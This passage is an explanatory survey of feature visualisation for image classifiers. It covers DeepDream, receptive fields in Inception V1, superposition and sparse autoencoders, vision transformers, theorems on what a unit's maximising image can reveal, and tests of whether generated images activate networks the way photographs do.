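Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, applies the method to one photograph of clouds at two depths. Using layer 4c, about halfway through the network, adds complex features. Using an earlier layer, 3b, strengthens edges and textures, which gives the sky an "impressionist" look. Mordvintsev and colleagues similarly got strokes and simple ornaments from low layers and whole objects from high ones.

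The training photographs determine which objects appear. The network that found birds in clouds was trained mostly on pictures of animals, and it also produced a "Pig-Snail" and a "Dog-Fish". A network trained on photographs of places produced architectural patterns when it started from noise. *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which announced the release of the code, includes a rocky landscape transformed by a places network. The starting picture also affects what appears. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

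A DeepDream picture shows what kinds of pattern a layer can detect and which parts of the photograph most resembled them. It does not show the network's decision about the photograph. A bird might appear in a cloud even if the network gave the original photograph a negligible bird score, because the loop can start from any activation above zero.

### From edges to objects in Inception V1

Much of this work used GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built it from a few ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine "Inception modules", labelled 3a to 5b. Each module applies filters 1, 3 and 5 positions wide in parallel with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block. The module then stacks the results as channels, of which module 4a has 512.

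The table follows the network from input to output. The field is the width of the square of image that can affect a unit.

| Layer | Widest field, in pixels | What some of its units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | Edges at a particular angle, contrasts between two colours |
| 3-wide convolution before 3a | 19 | Short lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| 3a | 59 | Longer curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
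| 3b | 91 | Parted fur, eyes, very small heads, boundaries between objects |
| 4a | 171 | Dog fur, curved patterns |
| 4e | 427 | Animal faces and car bodies (in one channel) |
| 5a | 587 | Balls of several kinds |

Features progress across the layers from edges through textures and patterns to parts and whole objects, but the stages overlap. Module 3b contains eye detectors alongside units that respond to little more than a spot of colour. Units are also easy to name at the wrong level. An automatic labelling method matched one channel in 3b to "cat", although the channel appears to respond to whiskers that point left.

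Later convolutional networks follow a similar order. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) made feature visualisations for MobileNet, a small network from 2017. They describe edges and fine textures in its early layers; honeycombs, grids and spirals in the middle; and fur, eyes and flower-like forms near the end. They interpreted the images themselves, without independent raters.

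### How much of the image reaches a unit

The region of the image that can affect a unit is its *receptive field*. Pixels outside the field have no effect on the activation, so their gradient is exactly zero and activation maximisation has no reason to change them. The width of the field grows from layer to layer:

*r*(new) = *r*(old) + (*k* − 1)·*j*

Here *k* is the width of the new layer's filter, and *j* is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A layer's stride is the number of positions its filter moves at a time. The formula holds because neighbouring positions in the previous layer correspond to regions of the image that start *j* pixels apart. The first of the *k* positions under the filter covers *r*(old) pixels, and each of the others adds another *j*.

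For Inception V1 the calculation starts from a single pixel, with *r* = 1 and *j* = 1.

1. The first filter is 7 wide with stride 2. The field is 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 pixels, and *j* becomes 2.
2. A pooling step is 3 wide with stride 2. The field is 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels, and *j* becomes 4.
3. The next filter to widen the field is 3 wide with stride 1. The field is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels, and *j* stays at 4.

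Filters 1 wide don't widen the receptive field, because *k* − 1 is zero. Another pooling step brings the field to 27 pixels and *j* to 8, so the 5-wide filters in 3a reach 27 + 4 × 8 = 59 pixels. By module 4b the widest field is 235 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel input image. Fields also vary between channels in the same module, from 107 to 171 pixels in 4a, depending on which filter produced the channel.

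A receptive field 19 pixels wide covers 0.7% of the input image. A unit with this field cannot respond to a whole arm that stretches across half the picture, though it can respond to the arm's outline or colour. So if no arm appears in visualisations of early layers, that is not evidence of whether the classifier uses arms.

In late layers, the size of the receptive field places very little limit on what a unit can detect. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated final receptive fields of 195 pixels for a version of AlexNet, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. In the more recent of these networks, the final field usually covers the entire image.

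The pixels in a unit's receptive field do not all influence it equally. With three layers of 3-wide filters and stride 1, seven pixels in a row can affect a unit, and the numbers of routes from them to the unit are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has seven times the influence of the outermost ones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence follows a bell curve and that the part of the field that matters is only a fraction of the theoretical one. The widths in the table are therefore upper limits.

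Image size also affects the result. A receptive field 91 pixels wide spans 41% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 20% of an image twice as wide. The same unit can therefore respond to a whole head in a small copy of a photograph and only to an eye in a large one. DeepDream programs use this effect. TensorFlow's version, for example, runs gradient ascent at five sizes, each 30% larger than the last, so that large patterns form first and finer ones fill them in.

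### Later layers combine earlier features

A unit needs more than a wide receptive field to detect eyes. A single filter 91 pixels wide would cover the same area as a unit in layer 3b, but it could only compute a weighted sum of pixels, which amounts to comparing the image with one fixed template.

Even a simple edge shows the limitation. Suppose a weighted sum *e* is positive when the left side of an edge is dark and negative when the right side is dark. Swapping dark and light flips the sign, so no single sum of this kind can be high for both. Two first-layer units can compute max(0, *e*) and max(0, −*e*), and a unit in the next layer can add them:

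max(0, *e*) + max(0, −*e*) = |*e*|

Soon after its first layer, Inception V1 has units that respond to an edge whichever side is dark. In later layers, units in 3a detect small circles by combining curves arranged in a ring, and units in 3b detect parted fur by combining patches of fur that lean in different directions. Another unit in 3a has mostly negative weights from colour detectors, so it is active where colour is missing.

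An image made for a late unit contains features at many levels of abstraction. An image for a dog class may show a face, fur and the fine lines that make up the fur. The viewer will probably notice the face, even if the class score depends mainly on the fur.

### Output units and hidden units

Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier of portraits relies on long hair, and that one unit in a hidden layer responds to it. If the hair affects the decision only through that unit, the logit can be written as

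*z* = *wh* + (everything else)

where *h* is the unit's activation and *w* is its weight in the decision. Removing the hair changes the logit by *w* times the change in *h*. An image made to maximise *h* would show hair quite clearly, but it would be the same image whether *w* was 5, 0.01 or zero, so it is evidence of encoding and not of reliance.

An image made to maximise the logit *z* depends on *w*, but also on every other cue that raises *z*, so it may combine hair with a collar, a smile and an office wall in unknown proportions. Visualising the output is more useful for forming suspicions about the decision, while visualising a hidden unit is better for finding out how the network represents a single cue.

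The auditor also has to recognise the cue, which may look different at each depth. In an early layer, skin tone would appear only as a colour, and a unit that responds to a shade of brown will also respond to wood and sand. Hair might activate the units in 3b that detect parted fur. In a network trained on many photographs of dogs, the images for those units could look like dog fur, and an auditor searching for human hair might miss them. In later layers, hair may be one component of a unit for whole heads. The network may also represent hair by a combination of units, with no single unit for it at any depth.

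### Directions instead of units

The channel in 4e that responds to both animal faces and car bodies suggests that units and concepts don't always match. *Feature Visualization* treats a layer's activations as coordinates in a space, where each channel is an axis and a weighted combination of channels is a direction. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced an image of a black-and-white mosaic.

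Early studies disagreed on whether single units are easier to interpret than random directions in a layer's activation space. Szegedy and others reported in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as single units, while Bau, Zhou and others found in 2017 that single units were interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units. It also says that there was almost no guidance at the time on how to choose a good direction.

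One explanation for mixed units is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could encode three concepts, with fur producing the activations (1, 0), car bodies (0, 1) and hair (0.7, 0.7). An image optimised to activate the first neuron will show fur, because fur activates it more than hair does, and an image for the second will show car bodies. Neither image shows hair, although the network encodes it. Activation along the direction (0.7, 0.7) is 0.98 for hair but only 0.7 for fur or car bodies.

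Sparse autoencoders search for such directions without being given a list of concepts. In a common version, the autoencoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, keeps only the *k* largest, and uses them to rebuild the activations:

*f* = TopK(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts the weights *W* and *V* and the constants *b* and *c* to bring *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Each column of *V* is then the direction of one feature. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from hair alone or from weaker fur and car signals together. If *k* is 1, only hair can rebuild them exactly. Limiting the number of features therefore favours a one-concept explanation when one concept is enough.

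The resulting features may not be concepts. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that features can change from one training run to the next, that one concept can be split among several features, and that one feature can mix several concepts.

### Vision transformers

In every layer of a vision transformer, a step called attention lets each patch of the image take in information from all the others, with no small filters to restrict what reaches a unit. In principle, a unit's receptive field is the whole image after a single layer, so growth in the receptive field cannot explain any progression from simple features to complex ones.

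Transformers show the progression anyway. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people labelled about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features from all layers of three transformers (an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP and DINOv2). Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects became more common later. One feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner falls within a single patch. A feature five layers later responds to the foreheads of various animals. Early features thus stay local even though attention could make them global, which suggests that the progression depends more on combining features than on how much of the image each feature can draw on.

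The researchers and 16 participants from outside the field also rated features and single neurons without knowing which was which, using 640 displays per layer. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, which an auditor with a list of everyday concepts would not think to look for.

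The same work traces how features contribute to a decision. It estimates the importance of the link from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

*I* = (∂*m*/∂*d*) · (∂*d*/∂*u*) · (*u* − *u*′)

where *m* is the class logit minus the average logit of all classes, and *u*′ is the typical value of *u*. The first two factors supply the information that an image of a hidden unit lacks, namely how strongly the decision responds to the unit. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features were green colour in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and the specific variety in layer 9.

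These estimates use gradients, so they need checking. The researchers kept only the features that the method selected, then measured how much of *m* remained on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet classifier retained an average of 94% across selections of different sizes, compared with 61% when the researchers selected single neurons in the same way.

A further experiment gives more direct evidence of reliance. Among the features leading to the class "freight car", the researchers found one for graffiti alongside others for containers and wheels. They switched off one suspicious feature of this kind for each of seven classes, then measured how well the class scores separated photographs of the real object from photographs showing only the accompanying item, such as graffiti. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and accuracy on ImageNet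 fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The classifier had therefore been using these features. However, earlier research had already found such problems in all seven classes, so the experiment does not show how often the method would find an unsuspected one.

The labels in this work came from the photographs and patches that activated each feature most, but attention makes such evidence harder to interpret. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that the patch where a feature is strongest may not contain its cause, because attention has already brought in information from elsewhere in the image. They used attribution methods to find the patches responsible. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. When they inserted patches into images, the patches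 they had identified controlled the features better than the most active ones did.

The context in photographs can also lead to a wrong description of a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for dense, intertwining branches. An AI model that was shown the photographs with the highest activations described the feature as a bird on a branch. The paper's alternative is to give a model that can describe pictures a blank white image, add the feature's direction to the activations of its vision network, and ask what it sees.

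To compare the methods, they generated new pictures from each explanation and checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the blank-image method scored 0.675 for the vision network of Google's Gemma 3, against 0.791 for explanations from photographs with the active regions highlighted. Combining the two scored 0.838. The blank-image method adds a direction to show what the rest of the model does with a feature, while photographs show what activates it, so each plausibly corrects some of the other's errors.

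Researchers have also applied activation maximisation to transformers, with less legible results. Zhu and Cangelosi compared images generated for the outputs of three convolutional networks and a transformer. The transformer's ladybird image had the expected red and black spots, but its images were generally more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole picture. Their method may also be a cause, because they adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels, and Fel and colleagues had found that a technique of this kind gives transformer images too much fine detail.

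*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used photographs on the grounds that generated images are less interpretable for transformers, but one of the two papers it cites for this studied convolutional networks. Its own findings suggest a more specific difficulty. Some transformer features respond to a position, such as one row of patches, whatever the picture shows there, so an image of a pattern is a poor way to show them.

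A feature's depth can vary in these networks too. Järve and colleagues trained autoencoders on a transformer at many stages of its training and matched features by whether they responded to the same images. Some features stayed in one layer, some spread over several, and others moved, more often towards the input than away from it. Most of the movement happened early in training, and the deeper layers settled first. An auditor who finds a feature for hair in one layer of a partly trained model should search the neighbouring layers again once training has finished.

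## What a unit's maximum can prove about its behaviour

Activation maximisation treats a unit as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, and looks for the *x* at which *f*(*x*) is largest. Geirhos and colleagues ask how much someone can infer about a function's other values from knowing where it peaks. They test understanding by prediction, so someone who understands a unit should be able to estimate how strongly it will respond to a new image.

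### Two classifiers with the same ideal image

A toy example shows the difficulty. Let *a* be the presence of a dumbbell in a picture and *b* the presence of an arm, each from 0 to 1. Two classifiers compute the dumbbell score as

*F* = (10*a* + *b*)/11 and *G* = (*a* + 10*b*)/11

| Picture | Score from *F* | Score from *G* |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell with an arm | 1 | 1 |
| Dumbbell alone | 0.91 | 0.09 |
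| Arm alone | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are lowest when the picture contains neither object and highest when it contains both. Perfect activation maximisation would therefore produce the same image for both classifiers, a dumbbell with an arm. *F* relies mainly on the dumbbell and *G* mainly on the arm, but the image would not reveal that difference. Guessing a score of 0.5 for a dumbbell alone would be wrong by 0.41 for either classifier, and any other guess would be further off for one of them.

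Any weighted sum whose inputs must lie between 0 and 1 reaches its maximum when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0. The image that maximises such a unit therefore shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

The result changes if the limit is instead that *a*² + *b*² must not exceed 1. Then *F* peaks at *a* = 0.995 and *b* = 0.0995, a dumbbell with a faint trace of an arm, and *G* peaks with the two values swapped. The ideal image now has the same proportions as the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that a regulariser could have a similar effect. The earlier example with a smooth and a fine pattern worked this way until the extra penalty on fine detail distorted the proportions. But classifiers are not weighted sums of arms and dumbbells, and a generator trained on photographs is unlikely to produce an arm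 that faint.

### Three grades of prediction

The general theory gives the user more than any real program delivers. The user learns exactly where the function is highest and lowest, and its values there, *M* and *m*. (Real gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak.) From this information the user predicts a value *g*(*x*) for every possible image, by any rule at all. Geirhos and colleagues consider three standards for the prediction:

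- **Exact.** *g*(*x*) equals *f*(*x*).
- **Approximate.** *g*(*x*) is within some chosen error of *f*(*x*).
- **Nearer the maximum or the minimum.** *g*(*x*) is on the correct side of the halfway value, *h* = (*m* + *M*)/2.

The last standard requires very little precision. For a dumbbell alone, the user would only have to know whether the score is above 0.5. The score is above 0.5 with *F* but not with *G*, so the user can't learn even this from the shared image.

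One rule always achieves something, which is to guess *h* for every image. Since every value of the function lies between *m* and *M*, the guess is never wrong by more than half the range. This is Proposition 1:

|*f*(*x*) − *h*| ≤ (*M* − *m*)/2 for every *x*

The rule ignores what the ideal image looks like. If feature visualisation helps, a rule that uses the image should be able to guarantee a smaller error.

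Theorem 1 rules this out for several broad classes of function, including neural networks. Take any rule and any function *f* in the class. The class then contains a function *f*′ with the same highest and lowest points, and the same values there, for which

max |*f*′(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≥ (*M* − *m*)/2

where the maximum is over all images *x*. However clever the rule, its guaranteed error is no smaller than that of the halfway guess.

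Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for the most lenient standard. Unless *f* is constant, there is again a function *f*′ with the same extremes, and some image for which the prediction is on the wrong side of *h*:

max |**1**[*f*′(*x*) > *h*] − **1**[*g*(*x*) > *h*]| = 1

Here **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

### Why the theorems hold

The proofs construct two functions that agree at the extremes and disagree in between. Suppose that *t* measures how much of an arm is visible, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

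*f*₁(*t*) = max(0, 2*t* − 1) and *f*₂(*t*) = min(1, 2*t*)

The first unit stays at 0 until half the arm is visible and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. A picture of a whole arm maximises both units and a picture with no arm minimises both, but when exactly half the arm is visible, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

The user has seen the same extremes for both units, so the prediction *g* must be the same for both. The two errors at *t* = ½ then satisfy

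|*f*₁ − *g*| + |*g* − *f*₂| ≥ |*f*₁ − *f*₂| = 1

so at least one of them is ½ or more, which is half the range. Theorem 2 follows from the same pair, because whichever side of ½ the prediction falls on, it is wrong for one of the units.

These functions are simple enough that general knowledge about the unit does not exclude them. Neither ever decreases, and each consists of two straight pieces. A tiny network can compute both exactly, since *f*₂(*t*) = max(0, 2*t*) − max(0, 2*t* − 1) on this range. Training doesn't exclude them either. If the training labels at each *t* are 1 with probability *f*₁(*t*) and 0 otherwise, *f*₁ has the lowest expected error.

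The theorems measure the largest error at any input, but these two units differ on more than one input. Averaged over all values of *t*, they differ by half the range. Each function also has a flat stretch, so it reaches one of its extremes at more than one point. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly removes these ties and barely changes the gap, and *F* and *G* have no ties to begin with.

### What the user would have to know in advance

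Geirhos and colleagues repeat the analysis for ten classes of function, from functions the user knows nothing about to functions that are almost fully specified.

| What the user knows about the function | Exact? | Approximate? | Nearer maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise average error | No | No | No |
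| It changes no faster than a known rate *L* | No | No | Only for small *L* |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic: more of any input never lowers it, or never raises it | No | No | No |
| It is convex: it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No | No |
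| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" applies to every function in the class at every input. A "no" generally means that every function in the class, apart from special cases such as constants, has the same extremes as some function that the user would predict badly.

Knowing that a function is convex, for example, helps a little. A convex function cannot rise above the line from its lowest point to its highest, so it has less room to vary. The guaranteed limit on the error could then fall from half the function's range to a quarter, but no further.

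A known limit on the rate of change can help more. A function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 has an average slope of 1. If the user knows that the slope never exceeds 1, the function must be a straight line, and its extremes determine it completely. If the slope can reach 2, both *f*₁ and *f*₂ are possible, and the halfway guess again gives the best guarantee.

The table's entry for weighted sums of several inputs applies to *F* and *G*. The paper's proof for this class mistakenly states that a function of two inputs can be recovered exactly whenever its lowest point is at (0, 0). *F* and *G* both have their lowest point there and have the same extremes, but they are different functions. The "no" in the table still holds, and the mistake makes the ideal image seem more informative than it is.

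### Whether trained networks are this awkward

The theorems show that a user can draw wrong conclusions about a unit from its maximum, but not how often this happens in real networks. Training may tend to produce units whose maximum is a good guide to the rest of their behaviour, and functions like *f*₁ and *f*₂ may be rare.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that they analyse the worst case, but reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that networks could easily learn in ordinary training, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. Saying how likely such functions are in practice would require a detailed theory of what networks learn from realistic data. No such theory exists, and they leave this as an open problem.

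They reply similarly to the finding that people do better than chance in some experiments. In one, participants saw feature visualisations for a unit and had to choose which of two photographs activated it strongly. The photographs had extremely high and extremely low activations, so this was easier than predicting the response to a random image. The theorems allow for a person guessing correctly about a particular unit. But for every unit that a person reads correctly, there is another possible unit with the same extremes that the same person would misread, and nobody currently knows how to tell in advance which kind they have. This means a correct reading can't be guaranteed, but it is a weaker reason to expect frequent mistakes, because training may never produce the units that people would misread.

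*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) examined channels in ResNet-50 across their whole range of activations instead of only at the top. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals, which nobody would predict from an image of its maximum. Another channel was more regular, responding to different kinds of birds at different levels. Trained networks therefore contain at least some units whose maximum doesn't reveal what else they respond to, although two examples can't show how common such units are.

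Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, found more regularity in biological neurons. They generated images that maximised the responses of neurons in the brain's visual system, then varied the images around those peaks. The responses formed smooth, bell-shaped curves. If units in classifiers behave similarly, abrupt changes near a peak may be rare. But smoothness would not separate *F* from *G*, because both are perfectly smooth. They differ in how quickly the score falls when the arm or the dumbbell fades, which a picture of the peak does not show. Finding that out requires measuring responses around the peak, as Wang and Ponce did.

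Geirhos and colleagues also tested a prediction of their theory, that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. They used 84 units of Inception V1 for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. Starting from 20 photographs that activated each unit strongly, they ran gradient ascent and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. For a linear function, it would not change. Units whose gradients changed direction less were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36, but this held only for the first few of the 512 steps. A second measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, had a correlation of 0.02. Geirhos and colleagues treat the result as very preliminary, which seems right because only one of the two measures showed the predicted relationship.

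If the link is real, designers could make networks more linear through their architecture or a penalty during training. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues suggest either abandoning activation maximisation for something very different or building networks that are known to satisfy much stronger assumptions. The second option would give the user the advance knowledge that the table requires, but an outside auditor could rely on it only after verifying that the network has the promised structure. They also note that their list of assumptions is not exhaustive, so a less restrictive one might be enough.

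### Adding more images

The theorems also assume that the user sees only the two extremes, but careful practitioners look at more. *Feature Visualization* recommends making varied images of each unit and looking at dataset examples (real photographs that activate the unit), including some that activate it only moderately.

Extra images could distinguish *F* from *G*. A program rewarded for variety might produce a dumbbell without an arm for *F*, because that image would still score 0.91. The same image would score 0.09 for *G*, so the program would be more likely to vary the dumbbell and keep the arm.

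Photographs can distinguish the classifiers only if *a* and *b* differ in at least one of them. If every dumbbell in the collection comes with an arm, and the two are always equally visible, then *a* = *b* in every photograph. Both formulas then reduce to *a*, and the classifiers give every photograph the same score, so a user could not tell them apart even by looking at the whole collection with its scores. Adding one photograph of a dumbbell on a bare floor would be enough to distinguish them.

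Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to dataset examples, because two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest peaks and differ greatly near them. This is true of any fixed number of peaks, but the argument is weaker for photographs chosen from the whole range of activations, because those also constrain the function between its extremes.

Many methods for describing units use only the photographs that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much this leaves out. They switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that most activated a channel accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. The top 15 are a sensible place to start looking, since they are about nine times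 as influential as their number would suggest, but most of a channel's effect on the network occurs at activations they don't show.

Top examples also make it hard to tell how general a unit is. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" describe those three pictures, and only the pictures where the unit is inactive show that "animal" is too broad. A better score is the overlap, which is the number of pictures where the unit is active and the description fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

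Guarantees become possible when the images are a random sample instead of the extremes. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a fixed list of *k* concepts and *n* images drawn at random from the kind of data that matters. They treat the unit as simply active or inactive, and measure how often each concept's presence matches the unit's state. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every measured match rate is within

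*r* = √( ln(2*k*/*δ*) / 2*n* )

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and *δ* = 0.05, *r* is 0.023. The concept that scores best on the sample is then at most 0.046 worse than the best on the list.

The match rate is a poor measure for rare concepts, because a unit that is almost always inactive matches any concept that is almost always absent. The overlap score avoids this problem, but *n* then counts only the images where the unit is active or the concept is present. If there are 500 such images, *r* rises to 0.10.

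This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because it is a much weaker guarantee. It covers only average agreement over one kind of data, so a user can still be wrong about any particular image. If dumbbells and arms always appear together in that data, a user of the method will correctly find that both concepts match the unit equally well, but won't learn which one matters.

### Exploring and confirming

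Research often separates exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them. An image can be a good source of hypotheses without being evidence about which of them is true. The image shared by *F* and *G* suggests that the score may depend on dumbbells, on arms or on both. A researcher could test this by showing each classifier a dumbbell alone. A second image of the same kind would not help, because both classifiers would again produce a dumbbell with an arm.

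Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend using the images only for exploration and always alongside other methods, such as dataset examples. Their measurements inside a trained network also support this advice, but the theorems are enough on their own. If different functions can share an ideal image, the image cannot show which of them the network computes.

A recent method shows that plausible readings of a neuron often fail when tested. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the photographs that activate a neuron most, crops them to the regions responsible and uses CLIP to propose concepts. It then generates new pictures of each concept with a text-to-image model and runs them through the classifier. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". New pictures of curly coats activated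 the neuron 98% of the time, while pictures of beards did so only 26% of the time.

They also tested concepts proposed by six earlier methods for neurons near the output of ResNet-50. On average, pictures of those concepts activated the corresponding neuron between 45% and 58% of the time. Their own method reached 86%, partly because it discards concepts that fail the check. All these concepts came from photographs rather than generated images, so the figures are not failure rates for feature visualisation, but they do show how unreliable a description based on a neuron's strongest responses can be. Passing this test shows that a concept activates the neuron, but not that the classifier relies on it.

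## Where the images and the network's normal working come apart

The theorems show that an ideal image can mislead, but they don't show what happens in a network that wasn't designed as a counterexample. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also measured activations inside an ordinary network. They reasoned that if an image made for the class "cat" explains how a network processes photographs of cats, the image and the photographs should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output.

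### Comparing activations layer by layer

They tested Inception V1 with images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, and maximised class outputs because everyone knows what a class output should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each. The photographs came from ImageNet, without those that the network misclassified. In each of 138 layers and sub-layers they measured three similarities:

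- *s*(same), between photographs of the same class
- *s*(different), between photographs of different classes
- *s*(made), between made images and photographs of the same class

The measure was rank correlation. It sorts a layer's activations by size for each of two images and compares the orderings, giving 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A made image's score in a layer is then

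(*s*(made) − *s*(different)) / (*s*(same) − *s*(different))

so 1 means that it resembles its class as much as another photograph of the class would, and 0 means that it does no better than a photograph of something else. With similarities of 0.50 for the same class, 0.40 for different classes and 0.42 for the made image, the score is 0.2.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity scores stayed close to 0. The activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a cat visualisation as to those for a photograph of a pizza. The scores rose in the last third, as expected, because the procedure maximises the final output. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a difference in the earliest layers, since a visualisation could have unusual colours and edges and still contain the right objects. But the low scores continued into layers whose units respond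 to parts of objects. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether any unusual image would have produced equally poor results. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two photographic baselines with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, a set that contains none of the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, even NINCO photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than the feature visualisations resembled photographs. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore can't explain the result, although the visualisations may be much further from the training photographs than NINCO is.

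Scores are unstable in layers where the two baselines are close together. If photographs of the same class have a similarity of 0.42 and photographs of different classes 0.40, a generated image scores −1 at 0.38 and 2 at 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers with a gap below 0.01 and smoothed the curve, but scores from layers with small gaps still deserve less weight. They also tested only one network, designed in 2014, and one way of generating images.

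### Why passing the check is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient. An image that fails it reaches the output through different units than photographs do, so it is poor evidence of how the network processes photographs. But even an image that passes may mislead. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, a unit might respond to the grass alone. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, because the network would process it like any photograph of a cow, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

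Real photographs automatically pass the check because it tests only whether the network processes an image normally. A photograph of a hand gripping a dumbbell passes whether or not the dumbbell score depends on the hand, so passing does not show that the network relies on a particular concept.

### Images with natural activations

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) reply that the unnatural activations come from a particular method and that a better one avoids them. Their program starts from a random image and adjusts it until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. It then raises the logit of the chosen class over 512 steps, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly changing the image's scale, angle and position. It adjusts pixels rather than waves because they found that using waves made the images less representative of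 the class.

They made these "prototypes" for 11 randomly chosen classes in two networks. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and measured how well the activations of various images correlated with that average across all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
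| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes were closer to the average than individual photographs. The table's averages would correspond to scores of about 1.4 and 1.6 on the scale of Geirhos and colleagues. By rank correlation, the prototypes did at least as well as photographs in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of Inception V1, and worse in the rest.

The same paper also supports the original criticism. It gives similarity scores for three ResNet-18 images made by the older method: a mosquito net (0.33), an Alaskan malamute (0.22) and a flute (0.31). All three scores are below the average for photographs of other classes.

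These numbers are evidence against the claim that activation maximisation always produces unnatural activations, but two features of the test weaken that evidence. First, Tagade and Rumbelow used path similarity to choose their settings, which makes a good result on the same measure less surprising. They tried 125 combinations of scale, rotation and shift on the goldfish class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest similarity, 0.564. Still, they did not just fit the settings to one case, because goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and similarity was also high in Inception V1.

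An image can also match the average of a class without resembling any member of it. Imagine a layer with four channels. Half the photographs of a class activate only the first channel, giving (1, 0, 0, 0), and half activate only the second, giving (0, 1, 0, 0), so the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A synthetic image that combines both kinds of photograph produces (1, 1, 0, 0). Its correlation with the average is 1, while each photograph's is only 0.58. The synthetic image therefore appears more typical than any photograph, although no photograph activates both channels. Comparing individual pairs, as Geirhos and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem. The synthetic image has a correlation of 0.58 with every photograph, while the average correlation between photographs is about 0.33.

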